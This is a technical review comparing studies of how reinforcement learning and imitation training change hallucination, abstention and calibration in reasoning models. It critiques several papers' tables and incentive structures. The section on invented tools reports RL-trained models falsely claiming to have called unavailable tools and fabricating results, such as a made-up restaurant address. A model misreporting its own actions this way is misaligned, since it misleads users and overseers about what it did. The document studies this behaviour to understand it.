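Tülu 3 is also limited as evidence about reasoning models because it doesn't write long chains of reasoning like R1's. Its last stage tests outcome rewards without much of the long reasoning that those rewards encourage in a reasoning model. A longer run that taught the model to reason at length could have a larger effect.

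### Li and Ng's six pairs

Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. But four of the six reasoning models are distilled versions of R1. Li and Ng included them because they reason similarly to models trained with reinforcement learning.

The other two are DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developer of the Qwen series. Li and Ng tested the models on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions; HalluQA, which has 450 questions in Chinese; and HaluEval-QA, which asks the model to choose the correct one of two answers. The table shows the pairs for which the paper lists both models' scores. Higher scores are better.

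| Pair | Training of the reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation only | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

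The HaluEval-QA scores for the distilled models are too low to trust. A model that picked between the two candidate answers at random would score about 50%. To score 11.6%, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would have to choose the false answer in almost nine out of ten pairs.

More likely, many of its replies contained no answer that the scoring could recognize. Li and Ng told the models to put their final answer inside special tags. A model that ran out of space while reasoning, or that answered without the tags, could have been scored as wrong. If at least half of the recognizable answers were right, no more than 23% of the replies contained one. The paper doesn't report how often models broke the format, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

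The ordinary models may also have lost points because of formatting, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 38.4% on the same test. Formatting could also explain the distilled models' very low scores on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, although a judge model graded those replies and might have accepted an answer without tags.

The drop from V3 to R1 is more believable. Li and Ng read 200 cases in which V3 chose the correct answer on HaluEval-QA and R1 didn't, and they traced most of the errors to mistakes in R1's reasoning. Because they selected only cases that R1 got wrong, their analysis helps explain the errors but doesn't measure how common they are. R1 was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so even a real drop wouldn't show which one caused it.

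However, Yao and colleagues found that R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, so R1 may recall more facts but resist misconceptions less well. Li and Ng also list scores for GPT-4o and o1, which aren't among their six pairs. The reasoning model, o1, did better on all three tests, scoring 62.4 on TruthfulQA against 59.0 for GPT-4o.

Some of the gap between the distilled models and the instruction-tuned models they are paired with could also come from instruction training that the distilled models never had. Li and Ng don't say that the distilled models started from those instruction-tuned models, and Yao and colleagues list plain base models as the predecessors of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

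### Invented tools

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning has a large effect concerns tools, which are programs a model can call to look something up or carry out an action. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning and tested it repeatedly during training to see how often it invented tools. Ravikumar used this study to argue that the habit of not abstaining spreads beyond mathematics.

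The researchers built two tests with 296 requests each. The model has no tools in the first test and only an irrelevant one in the second, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could answer even partly from memory, so the right response is always to admit that the necessary tool is missing. When asked to look up the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

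The researchers first trained this model with GRPO on tasks that require tools. As its performance on the tasks improved, it invented tools more often. They then repeated the experiment using only GSM8K's school math problems, and the model again invented tools more often in both tests. They plot this rise without giving exact figures, so its size is unclear. Still, this is direct evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model less likely to respond that it can't do a task unrelated to mathematics.

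An experiment trained the same model on the tool tasks in two ways to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the reward. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly.

| Model | Invented tool use, no tools available | Invented tool use, irrelevant tool available | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
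| After reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning, not with reinforcement learning in general. The versions with and without reasoning used the same data, reward and settings, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons. But the version with reasoning learned the task much better, raising its reward by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other version. Some of the difference in invented tools may reflect how much each version learned. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning version, when its reward was about 0.28, like the other version's.

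Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for the increase, however. Yin and colleagues also compared models that differed in other ways.

| Comparison | No tools available | Irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
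| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

The distilled models invented tools far more often than R1 did, so imitation of a tendency R1 acquired through reinforcement learning can explain at most part of their behavior. With no tools available, R1's rate was 6.8 points above V3's, while the two distilled models' rates were 39.5 and 33.8 points above those of their counterparts. The distilled models are much smaller than R1, which may have made the problem worse.

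The Qwen3 comparisons keep the weights fixed and only switch reasoning on or off. With no tools available, the 8B model's increase of 1.3 points is about four requests out of 296, well within chance. The larger increase with an irrelevant tool suggests that reasoning can cause the error without further training.

Training only slightly weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, lowering its score on a standard test from 62.4 to 59.8, and the model became better at calling tools that did exist. Explicitly telling it not to use unavailable tools reduced how often it invented them only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training on examples of honest refusals reduced the rate to 55.8%, but the model also lost nearly half of what it had gained on the training task.

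Yin and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity stayed above 0.9 for math problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for requests involving tools. The training might have disturbed how the model handles such requests, but the amount of change doesn't by itself explain the behavior, because training the model on tool tasks changed its internal activity about as much for math problems as for tool requests.

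These results are only partly relevant to false claims about the world. The made-up restaurant address is an ordinary factual hallucination, and a user could act on it. But the tests also count attempts to call a missing tool, which may only produce an error message, and the published rates don't separate the two. Every request in the tests is impossible to fulfil, so the tests are more like sets of unanswerable questions than like SimpleQA. They show that a model can become less likely to admit a limitation, but not whether it recalls facts less accurately.

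### One model trained both ways

Training separate copies of one model on the same problems gives a better comparison of the two methods. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another imitated long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, and a third imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode switched off. The imitation data included only solutions that reached the correct answer, so those two copies had no examples of abstention to learn from.

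| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HaluEval (hallucination) | CoQA (questions in conversation) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 35.7 | 10.0 | 69.2 |
| Imitation of long reasoning | 85.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 42.3 |
| Imitation with reasoning mode off | 77.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 40.7 | 28.2 | 70.0 |

At first sight, reinforcement learning improved the model's HaluEval score and imitation drastically lowered it. Imitating solutions written without the reasoning mode lowered the score nearly as much as imitating long reasoning did, so if these scores are sound, imitation itself caused the drop and the length of the reasoning hardly mattered.

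These results are doubtful, however, because a model that scores 85% on difficult mathematics is unlikely to understand only 1.7% of questions in an ordinary conversation. Both imitation copies had also become much worse at following instructions, perhaps including those on how to present an answer. Unreadable replies could therefore account for much of the drop on HaluEval, as they may in Li and Ng's results. The 5-point gain from reinforcement learning could also come partly from better formatting.

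Huan and colleagues propose that imitation makes a model forget because it changes the model's internal activity more than reinforcement learning does. Their own measurements don't fit this well. On the group of tests that includes HaluEval, internal activity shifted by almost the same amount after imitation of long reasoning (38.2 units) as after reinforcement learning (36.9), but the HaluEval scores were 2.3 after imitation and 40.7 after reinforcement learning.

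A smaller experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) suggests that training intensity may matter more than the method. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K and tested it on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where formatting is less likely to cause problems.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% |
| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 29.5% |
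| Aggressive supervised fine-tuning | 42.0% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% |

Mild imitation did no more damage than reinforcement learning and improved the model's math more. Only the aggressive version, which Nie designed to provoke forgetting, caused a clear loss. Nie did not test equally aggressive reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer when a developer trains a model aggressively. The examples were solutions to school math problems, and the model is tiny by current standards.

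Nie then used the damaged model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The student began its own responses, the teacher continued them, and the student learned to imitate the continuations. The student scored 27.5% on TruthfulQA, higher than its teacher. Nie argues that training does less harm when it starts from text the model would write itself, as reinforcement learning always does. The recall experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, since repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses worked almost as well as reinforcement learning.

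*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the difference. Under its assumptions, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy the model already has for reaching correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only those in its training examples. In the paper's experiments, supervised fine-tuning also did more damage when the student and teacher were a poor match. Gemma-3-12B forgot more than Qwen3-14B after both learned from another Qwen model.

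This theory is less reassuring about abstention, because declining to answer doesn't produce correct answers. A model could keep its general knowledge but lose its tendency to abstain.

Later work suggests that imitation doesn't always harm a model outside its training subject. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes a study in which Ren and colleagues revisited Huan's experiment and found that imitating long reasoning can improve reasoning in other subjects. The result depended on the length of training, the quality of the examples and the ability of the base model. The study concerned reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the models also kept their ability to abstain.

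### The comparisons side by side

Either method can reduce abstention without the other. Imitation did so in two large models, and reinforcement learning did so in the small models that Shi and colleagues trained. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only cause, but it can't be ruled out just because many of the best-known results come from distilled models.

The case against reinforcement learning is weaker for factual accuracy. In experiments by Nie and by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning left scores roughly unchanged or higher, although neither study counted abstentions. The main evidence that it lowers accuracy comes from Yao and colleagues, who found a drop on TriviaQA in three models trained without a cold start but didn't control the training.

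In the table, "counterpart" means that the study compared the trained model with a related model that may not have been its starting checkpoint.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Training change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Imitation of R1's reasoning | Abstention on unanswerable questions | 66% → 46% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Imitation of long reasoning | Abstention on unanswerable questions | 71% → 43% |
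| Kirichenko and colleagues | Tülu 3 after preference training, 8B and 70B | Reinforcement learning | Abstention on unanswerable questions | 53% → 51% and 67% → 66% |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Abstention on unanswerable math problems | 30% → 8% |
| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | One untrained model | Supervised stages of four factuality methods | Abstention on SimpleQA | 81.2% → between 0.1% and 86.0% |
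| Yao and colleagues | Three base models, 7B to 32B | Reinforcement learning without a cold start | TriviaQA accuracy | Fell by 5.6 to 29.9 points |
| Li and Ng | DeepSeek-V3 (counterpart) | Imitation and reinforcement learning | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 53.0% → 45.2% |
| Li and Ng | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (counterpart) | Imitation of R1's reasoning | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 36.7% → 6.9%, possibly affected by formatting |
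| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on tool tasks, with reasoning | Invented tool use, no tools available | 34.8% → 90.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on tool tasks, without reasoning | Invented tool use, no tools available | 34.8% → 41.4% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Invented tool use, no tools available | Rose during training |
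| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on factual questions | Recall of facts the model had missed | 0% → 0.96% or 10.1% |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Imitation of long reasoning or reinforcement learning, both on mathematics | HaluEval accuracy | 35.7% → 2.3% or 40.7%, possibly affected by formatting |
| Nie | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Mild imitation, aggressive imitation or reinforcement learning, all on mathematics | TruthfulQA accuracy | 30.0% → 29.5%, 24.5% or 29.0% |

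## Whether models lose their sense of uncertainty or stop expressing it

When a model abstains less often after training, its internal activity may no longer differ between questions it can and can't answer, or the difference may remain but the model may be less likely to act on it. If the difference remains, a developer might get the model to abstain again with a better prompt or a little more training. Repair is harder if the difference is gone, because telling a model to abstain when unsure won't help if its internal activity doesn't reflect how likely it is to be wrong.

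### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

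ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the same model gave every answer 62% confidence, its ECE would be 0 because it is right 62 times out of 100, but nobody could use that confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The model in the table scores about 0.60.

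### Agreement between repeated answers

Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of responses that agreed with it as the model's confidence. The table gives the ECE for four reasoning models and their counterparts.

| Reasoning model | Recipe | ECE, counterpart → reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Cold start, then reinforcement | 0.146 → 0.120 |
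| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement alone | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 0.112 → 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 0.110 → 0.183 |

Calibration got worse in the three single-stage models and slightly better in the two-stage one. Calibration error rose most in Qwen3-14B, which had no reinforcement learning of its own and scored slightly higher on TriviaQA than its base model. So calibration can worsen without reinforcement learning on the model itself, and without a loss of accuracy on the same test.

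All four counterparts are base models, and base models are unusually well calibrated by this measure. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, grouping answers with the same meaning. Base models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

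Their explanation is based on how base models learn. If a model gave an answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by giving the answer less often. Training should produce such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate from the start how likely it is to give each answer. When the model reasons first, its answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet, so that likelihood is much harder to estimate.

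If this account is right, almost any further training, or just writing out reasoning, could have caused the worse calibration that Yao and colleagues measured. GLM-4-Z1-32B doesn't fit the pattern, since it was better calibrated than a base model.

Outcome rewards could also make repeated answers agree too much. Suppose a model's stored information gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. Its average reward is 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it gives the two answers in those proportions, but 0.60 if it always gives the first. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for average reward can leave a model with much of its probability on a single output. If the model always gave the first answer, ten samples would suggest complete confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time, even if the model's internal activity still reflected the original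 odds. Poor calibration by this measure therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost its sense of uncertainty or stopped expressing it.

DeepMath-Zero doesn't seem to have gone that far. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. DeepMath-Zero got about 34% of TriviaQA questions right, so given its ECE, its ten answers agreed at most about half the time on average. Its answers were too consistent for their accuracy, but they still varied a lot.

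### A probe that can't settle the matter

Yao and colleagues tried to determine whether models had lost their sense of uncertainty or stopped expressing it by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe used the activity at the last token of each question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They trained it on TriviaQA and held out 20% of the questions for testing. The probe did worse on single-stage models than on their counterparts, and the researchers concluded that the single-stage models had lost information about their uncertainty.

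But the results they published for the probe are almost identical to the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning model | Probe accuracy (%), counterpart → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy (%), counterpart → reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
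| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

Nine of the ten figures match to the decimal place. The 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is also implausible for a probe with only two possible predictions. The model got 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that predicted "wrong" every time would score about 84.5%.

The matches more likely come from accuracy figures ending up in the wrong table than from a probe that always predicted "right". Such a probe would have the same accuracy as the model overall, but the held-out fifth contains only about 3,600 questions, so chance would usually move the result by several tenths of a point. Either way, the table in the May 2025 version of the paper can't support the claim that uncertainty disappears from the models' internal activity, though the claim could still be true.

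Even correct figures would need careful reading. A probe can easily reach high accuracy on a model that is nearly always wrong, so raw accuracy isn't comparable between models that differ this much. AUROC would be a better measure.

### Signals that a question has no answer

Another probing study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence that a signal can survive. It tested five reasoning models on altered competition problems from SUM, the dataset that *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* introduced. The researchers used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems to train probes to tell the two apart from the models' internal activity during reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

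The models still often failed to abstain, even though the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 16.9% of the unanswerable problems. It gave a definite answer to 27.8% and reached the length limit while still reasoning on the other 55.3%, so most of its failures were unfinished responses rather than false answers.

Liu and colleagues then used the probe while the model was reasoning. When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted a warning about missing information and an instruction not to guess. They also let the model stop reasoning early. The table gives the results on SUM with and without this intervention.

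| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. We would expect this if the models already had a usable signal of uncertainty but weren't acting on it.

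Abstention also rose by 7 to 30 points on UMWP, which has simpler word problems from a different source. This makes it less likely that the probe relied only on quirks of SUM, such as traces left when another model altered the problems.

Some of the study's other evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often did so correctly. But the request revealed that the problem was flawed, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the models would have found the flaw unprompted.

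The study also has no results for the models before their reasoning training. If a probe would have been 95% accurate on the earlier models, for example, training could have weakened the signal considerably and still left enough for the intervention to work.

### What a system prompt recovers

Developers can also get a model to abstain more often without reading its internal activity. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question) describing the kinds of question that call for abstention. With this prompt, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often on AbstentionBench, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate (precision) didn't fall significantly.

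The precision result matters because a prompt could raise abstention just by making a model decline everything. These models must have had some way to tell the two kinds of question apart. In the hallucination tax experiment, abstention recovered quickly once training included unanswerable problems. That also fits the idea that models still sense uncertainty but stop expressing it, although the training could have taught them to abstain anew.

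Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that their prompt fixes the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. Their doubt is reasonable because a model given a list of situations to look for can match a question to the list without weighing the evidence for any particular answer, and it may still answer a question whose flaw isn't on the list. The prompt also helped models that had no reasoning training, so the improvement doesn't show that the prompt restored what that training had removed.

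Prompts don't always work this well. An explicit instruction not to use unavailable tools made little difference to the model that Yin and colleagues trained.

### Confidence in the model's own words

Asking a model how confident it is may be the simplest way to find out. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts answer questions and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared each pair of models on six datasets, and the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows some of the TriviaQA results.

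| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4-32B-0414 → GLM-Z1-32B-0414 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

The GLM comparison is the most informative because the developer built the reasoning model from the ordinary model it is compared with. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, the model's accuracy fell from 64% to 57% after the reasoning training, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely, with ECE improving from 0.246 to 0.209.

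The published figures for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on need checking because they are identical on every measure and dataset in the main tables. Two different models would almost never produce identical results, so one row is probably a copy of the other. This affects the count of 33 but not the three pairs above.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the models reason rather than to their training. When they gave GLM-4-32B-0414 three examples of long reasoning to follow, without changing its weights, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, matching the reasoning model's. The other two ordinary models they tested this way also improved.

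They also edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked for its confidence again. Removing the passages where it considered alternatives or changed course raised its ECE from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning. Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The model was then overconfident overall, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, so it still had some information about its reliability without the words that usually express it.

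### Why another study found overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an early reasoning version of Gemini on five sets of questions. The models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on easy tests and poorly calibrated on hard ones such as SimpleQA. For three of the models, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was close to −1. We would expect this if the models stated similarly high confidence on easy and hard tests.

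The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models are overconfident, but they didn't test the models' ordinary counterparts, so their results don't show that reasoning training caused the overconfidence. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary models but rarely stated confidence below 55%. On NonambigQA, where the reasoning models got roughly half the questions right, their expected calibration error was still about 0.2 or higher.

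The studies differ more on the effect of longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues stopped models at successive points and found that calibration generally improved the longer the models reasoned. Mei and colleagues raised the effort setting of o3-mini and the thinking budget of Claude, and they state in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. But in their results, accuracy and calibration both improved on average. On difficult science questions, for example, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5.

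Calibration worsened where extra reasoning added few right answers. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals the model's average stated confidence. It rose by 2 points for Claude and by 7 for o3-mini, which became more confident in its errors as it reasoned for longer.

These results are compatible if reasoning improves calibration at first and then stops helping. When Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue past their normal stopping point, calibration didn't reliably improve further.

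Mei and colleagues also tested whether another prompt could correct the overconfidence. They gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, told it to look for flaws, and asked for a new confidence estimate for the original answer. This improved calibration for R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. So R1 and o3-mini could express some of the missing uncertainty without further training.

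### Training models to state their confidence

An outcome reward does not directly affect the confidence a model states, because a correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether the model calls it certain or doubtful. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that calibration therefore needs separate training, and observes that stated confidence tends to collapse to a few values. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with checkable rewards makes models overconfident in wrong answers.

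Ma and colleagues also argue that improving accuracy and reducing calibration error pull a model's weights in conflicting directions. They trained the two objectives separately, which matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and greatly reduced overconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead reports that its method improved both accuracy and calibration. Both papers tested models on mathematics and code, so neither shows whether the improvement extends to factual questions.

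If a model nearly always states 95% confidence, reinforcement learning has few lower figures to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with confidence targets taken from the model's own repeated attempts. Calibration improved across 16 benchmarks. The attempts therefore contained information about the model's reliability that its stated confidence had left out, but the supervised stage may have taught the model a new skill instead of restoring one it already had.

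### False answers that resemble recalled facts

Some errors may leave no signal to recover. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false answer. A model that has learned almost nothing about an obscure person may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a plausible guess such as Portland. But a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may say he was born there. In the paper's example, the same association produces a correct answer when the question is where he studied.

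To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the name. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were of this kind. They made up about 29% of errors on well-known subjects and about 1% of errors on obscure ones.

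Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct recall. Both depended on the same stages of processing, and the model's activity just before answering overlapped between the two. The researchers acknowledge that part of this similarity follows from how they sorted the errors, but they also found it when they disrupted other parts of the process.

Probes separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for other errors. The probability the model assigned to its own answer performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

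Training the model to decline had the same limits. After training on errors without a strong association, Llama-3-8B declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as questions it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). Training directly on associated errors raised the first figure only to 33%.

Prompting a model to abstain when unsure can do very little about such errors, whether or not the model has had reasoning training. However, Cheang and colleagues tested only short completions by ordinary models. A reasoning model that considers both Chicago and Honolulu before answering might notice a conflict that it would miss if it answered directly.

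## Training on unanswerable questions and paying for abstention

Prompts and probes can make a model abstain more often without changing the training reward. Several research groups have instead changed the reward so that abstaining sometimes gets a higher reward than guessing. This can greatly reduce wrong answers, but some of the resulting models decline questions they could have answered.

### Making problems unanswerable

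After measuring the hallucination tax, Shi and colleagues tried to remove it by replacing some of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems by deleting a necessary detail, making a necessary detail vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. In one example from the instructions given to o3-mini, a runner's parents will donate $10 for the first kilometer of a race and double the amount for each kilometer after that. The altered version leaves out the length of the race, so nobody can work out the total.

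The instructions told o3-mini to avoid giveaway words such as "unknown" and to try to solve each altered problem and confirm that it couldn't. It could leave a problem unchanged if no sensible alteration was possible.

Two of the researchers checked random samples by hand and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's problems valid, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o, which often produced problems that were still answerable or obviously broken. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52), so the true share of valid problems is uncertain. If an altered problem still has an answer, training rewards the model for abstaining and gives it no reward for solving the problem.

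The new reward is 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares standard training with training in which unanswerable problems made up 10% of the data.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP: abstained | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
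| SelfAware: abstained | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| SUM: abstained | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| GSM8K: correct | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| AMC23: correct | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

(The paper misprints two of the differences. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 19 points on SelfAware, not 15, and Llama lost 4 points on GSM8K, not 1.)

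In the three larger models, this training more than reversed the drop in abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP questions before any reinforcement learning and on 85% after this training. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 0 to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on AMC23. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a 10-point drop is four problems, but all four models did worse on it.

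The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. At 30%, it abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable test questions. With smaller proportions, it probably abstained too rarely during training for the reward to have much effect. In the 10% mix, about 100 of the 1,024 responses in each training step were to unanswerable problems. A model that abstained on 1% of those would receive the reward for abstaining about once per step.

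Shi and colleagues also tried mixes of 1% and 50%. The 1% mix had little effect on abstention in any model. With the 50% mix, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones was about 45%, compared with 55% after standard training. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

### How the mix changes the incentive

The paper doesn't analyze when its reward favors abstaining, but the answer follows from the reward rule. Suppose a share *u* of the training problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. If it has a probability *p* of solving an answerable problem, then on average

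- attempting earns (1 − *u*) × *p*
- abstaining earns *u*

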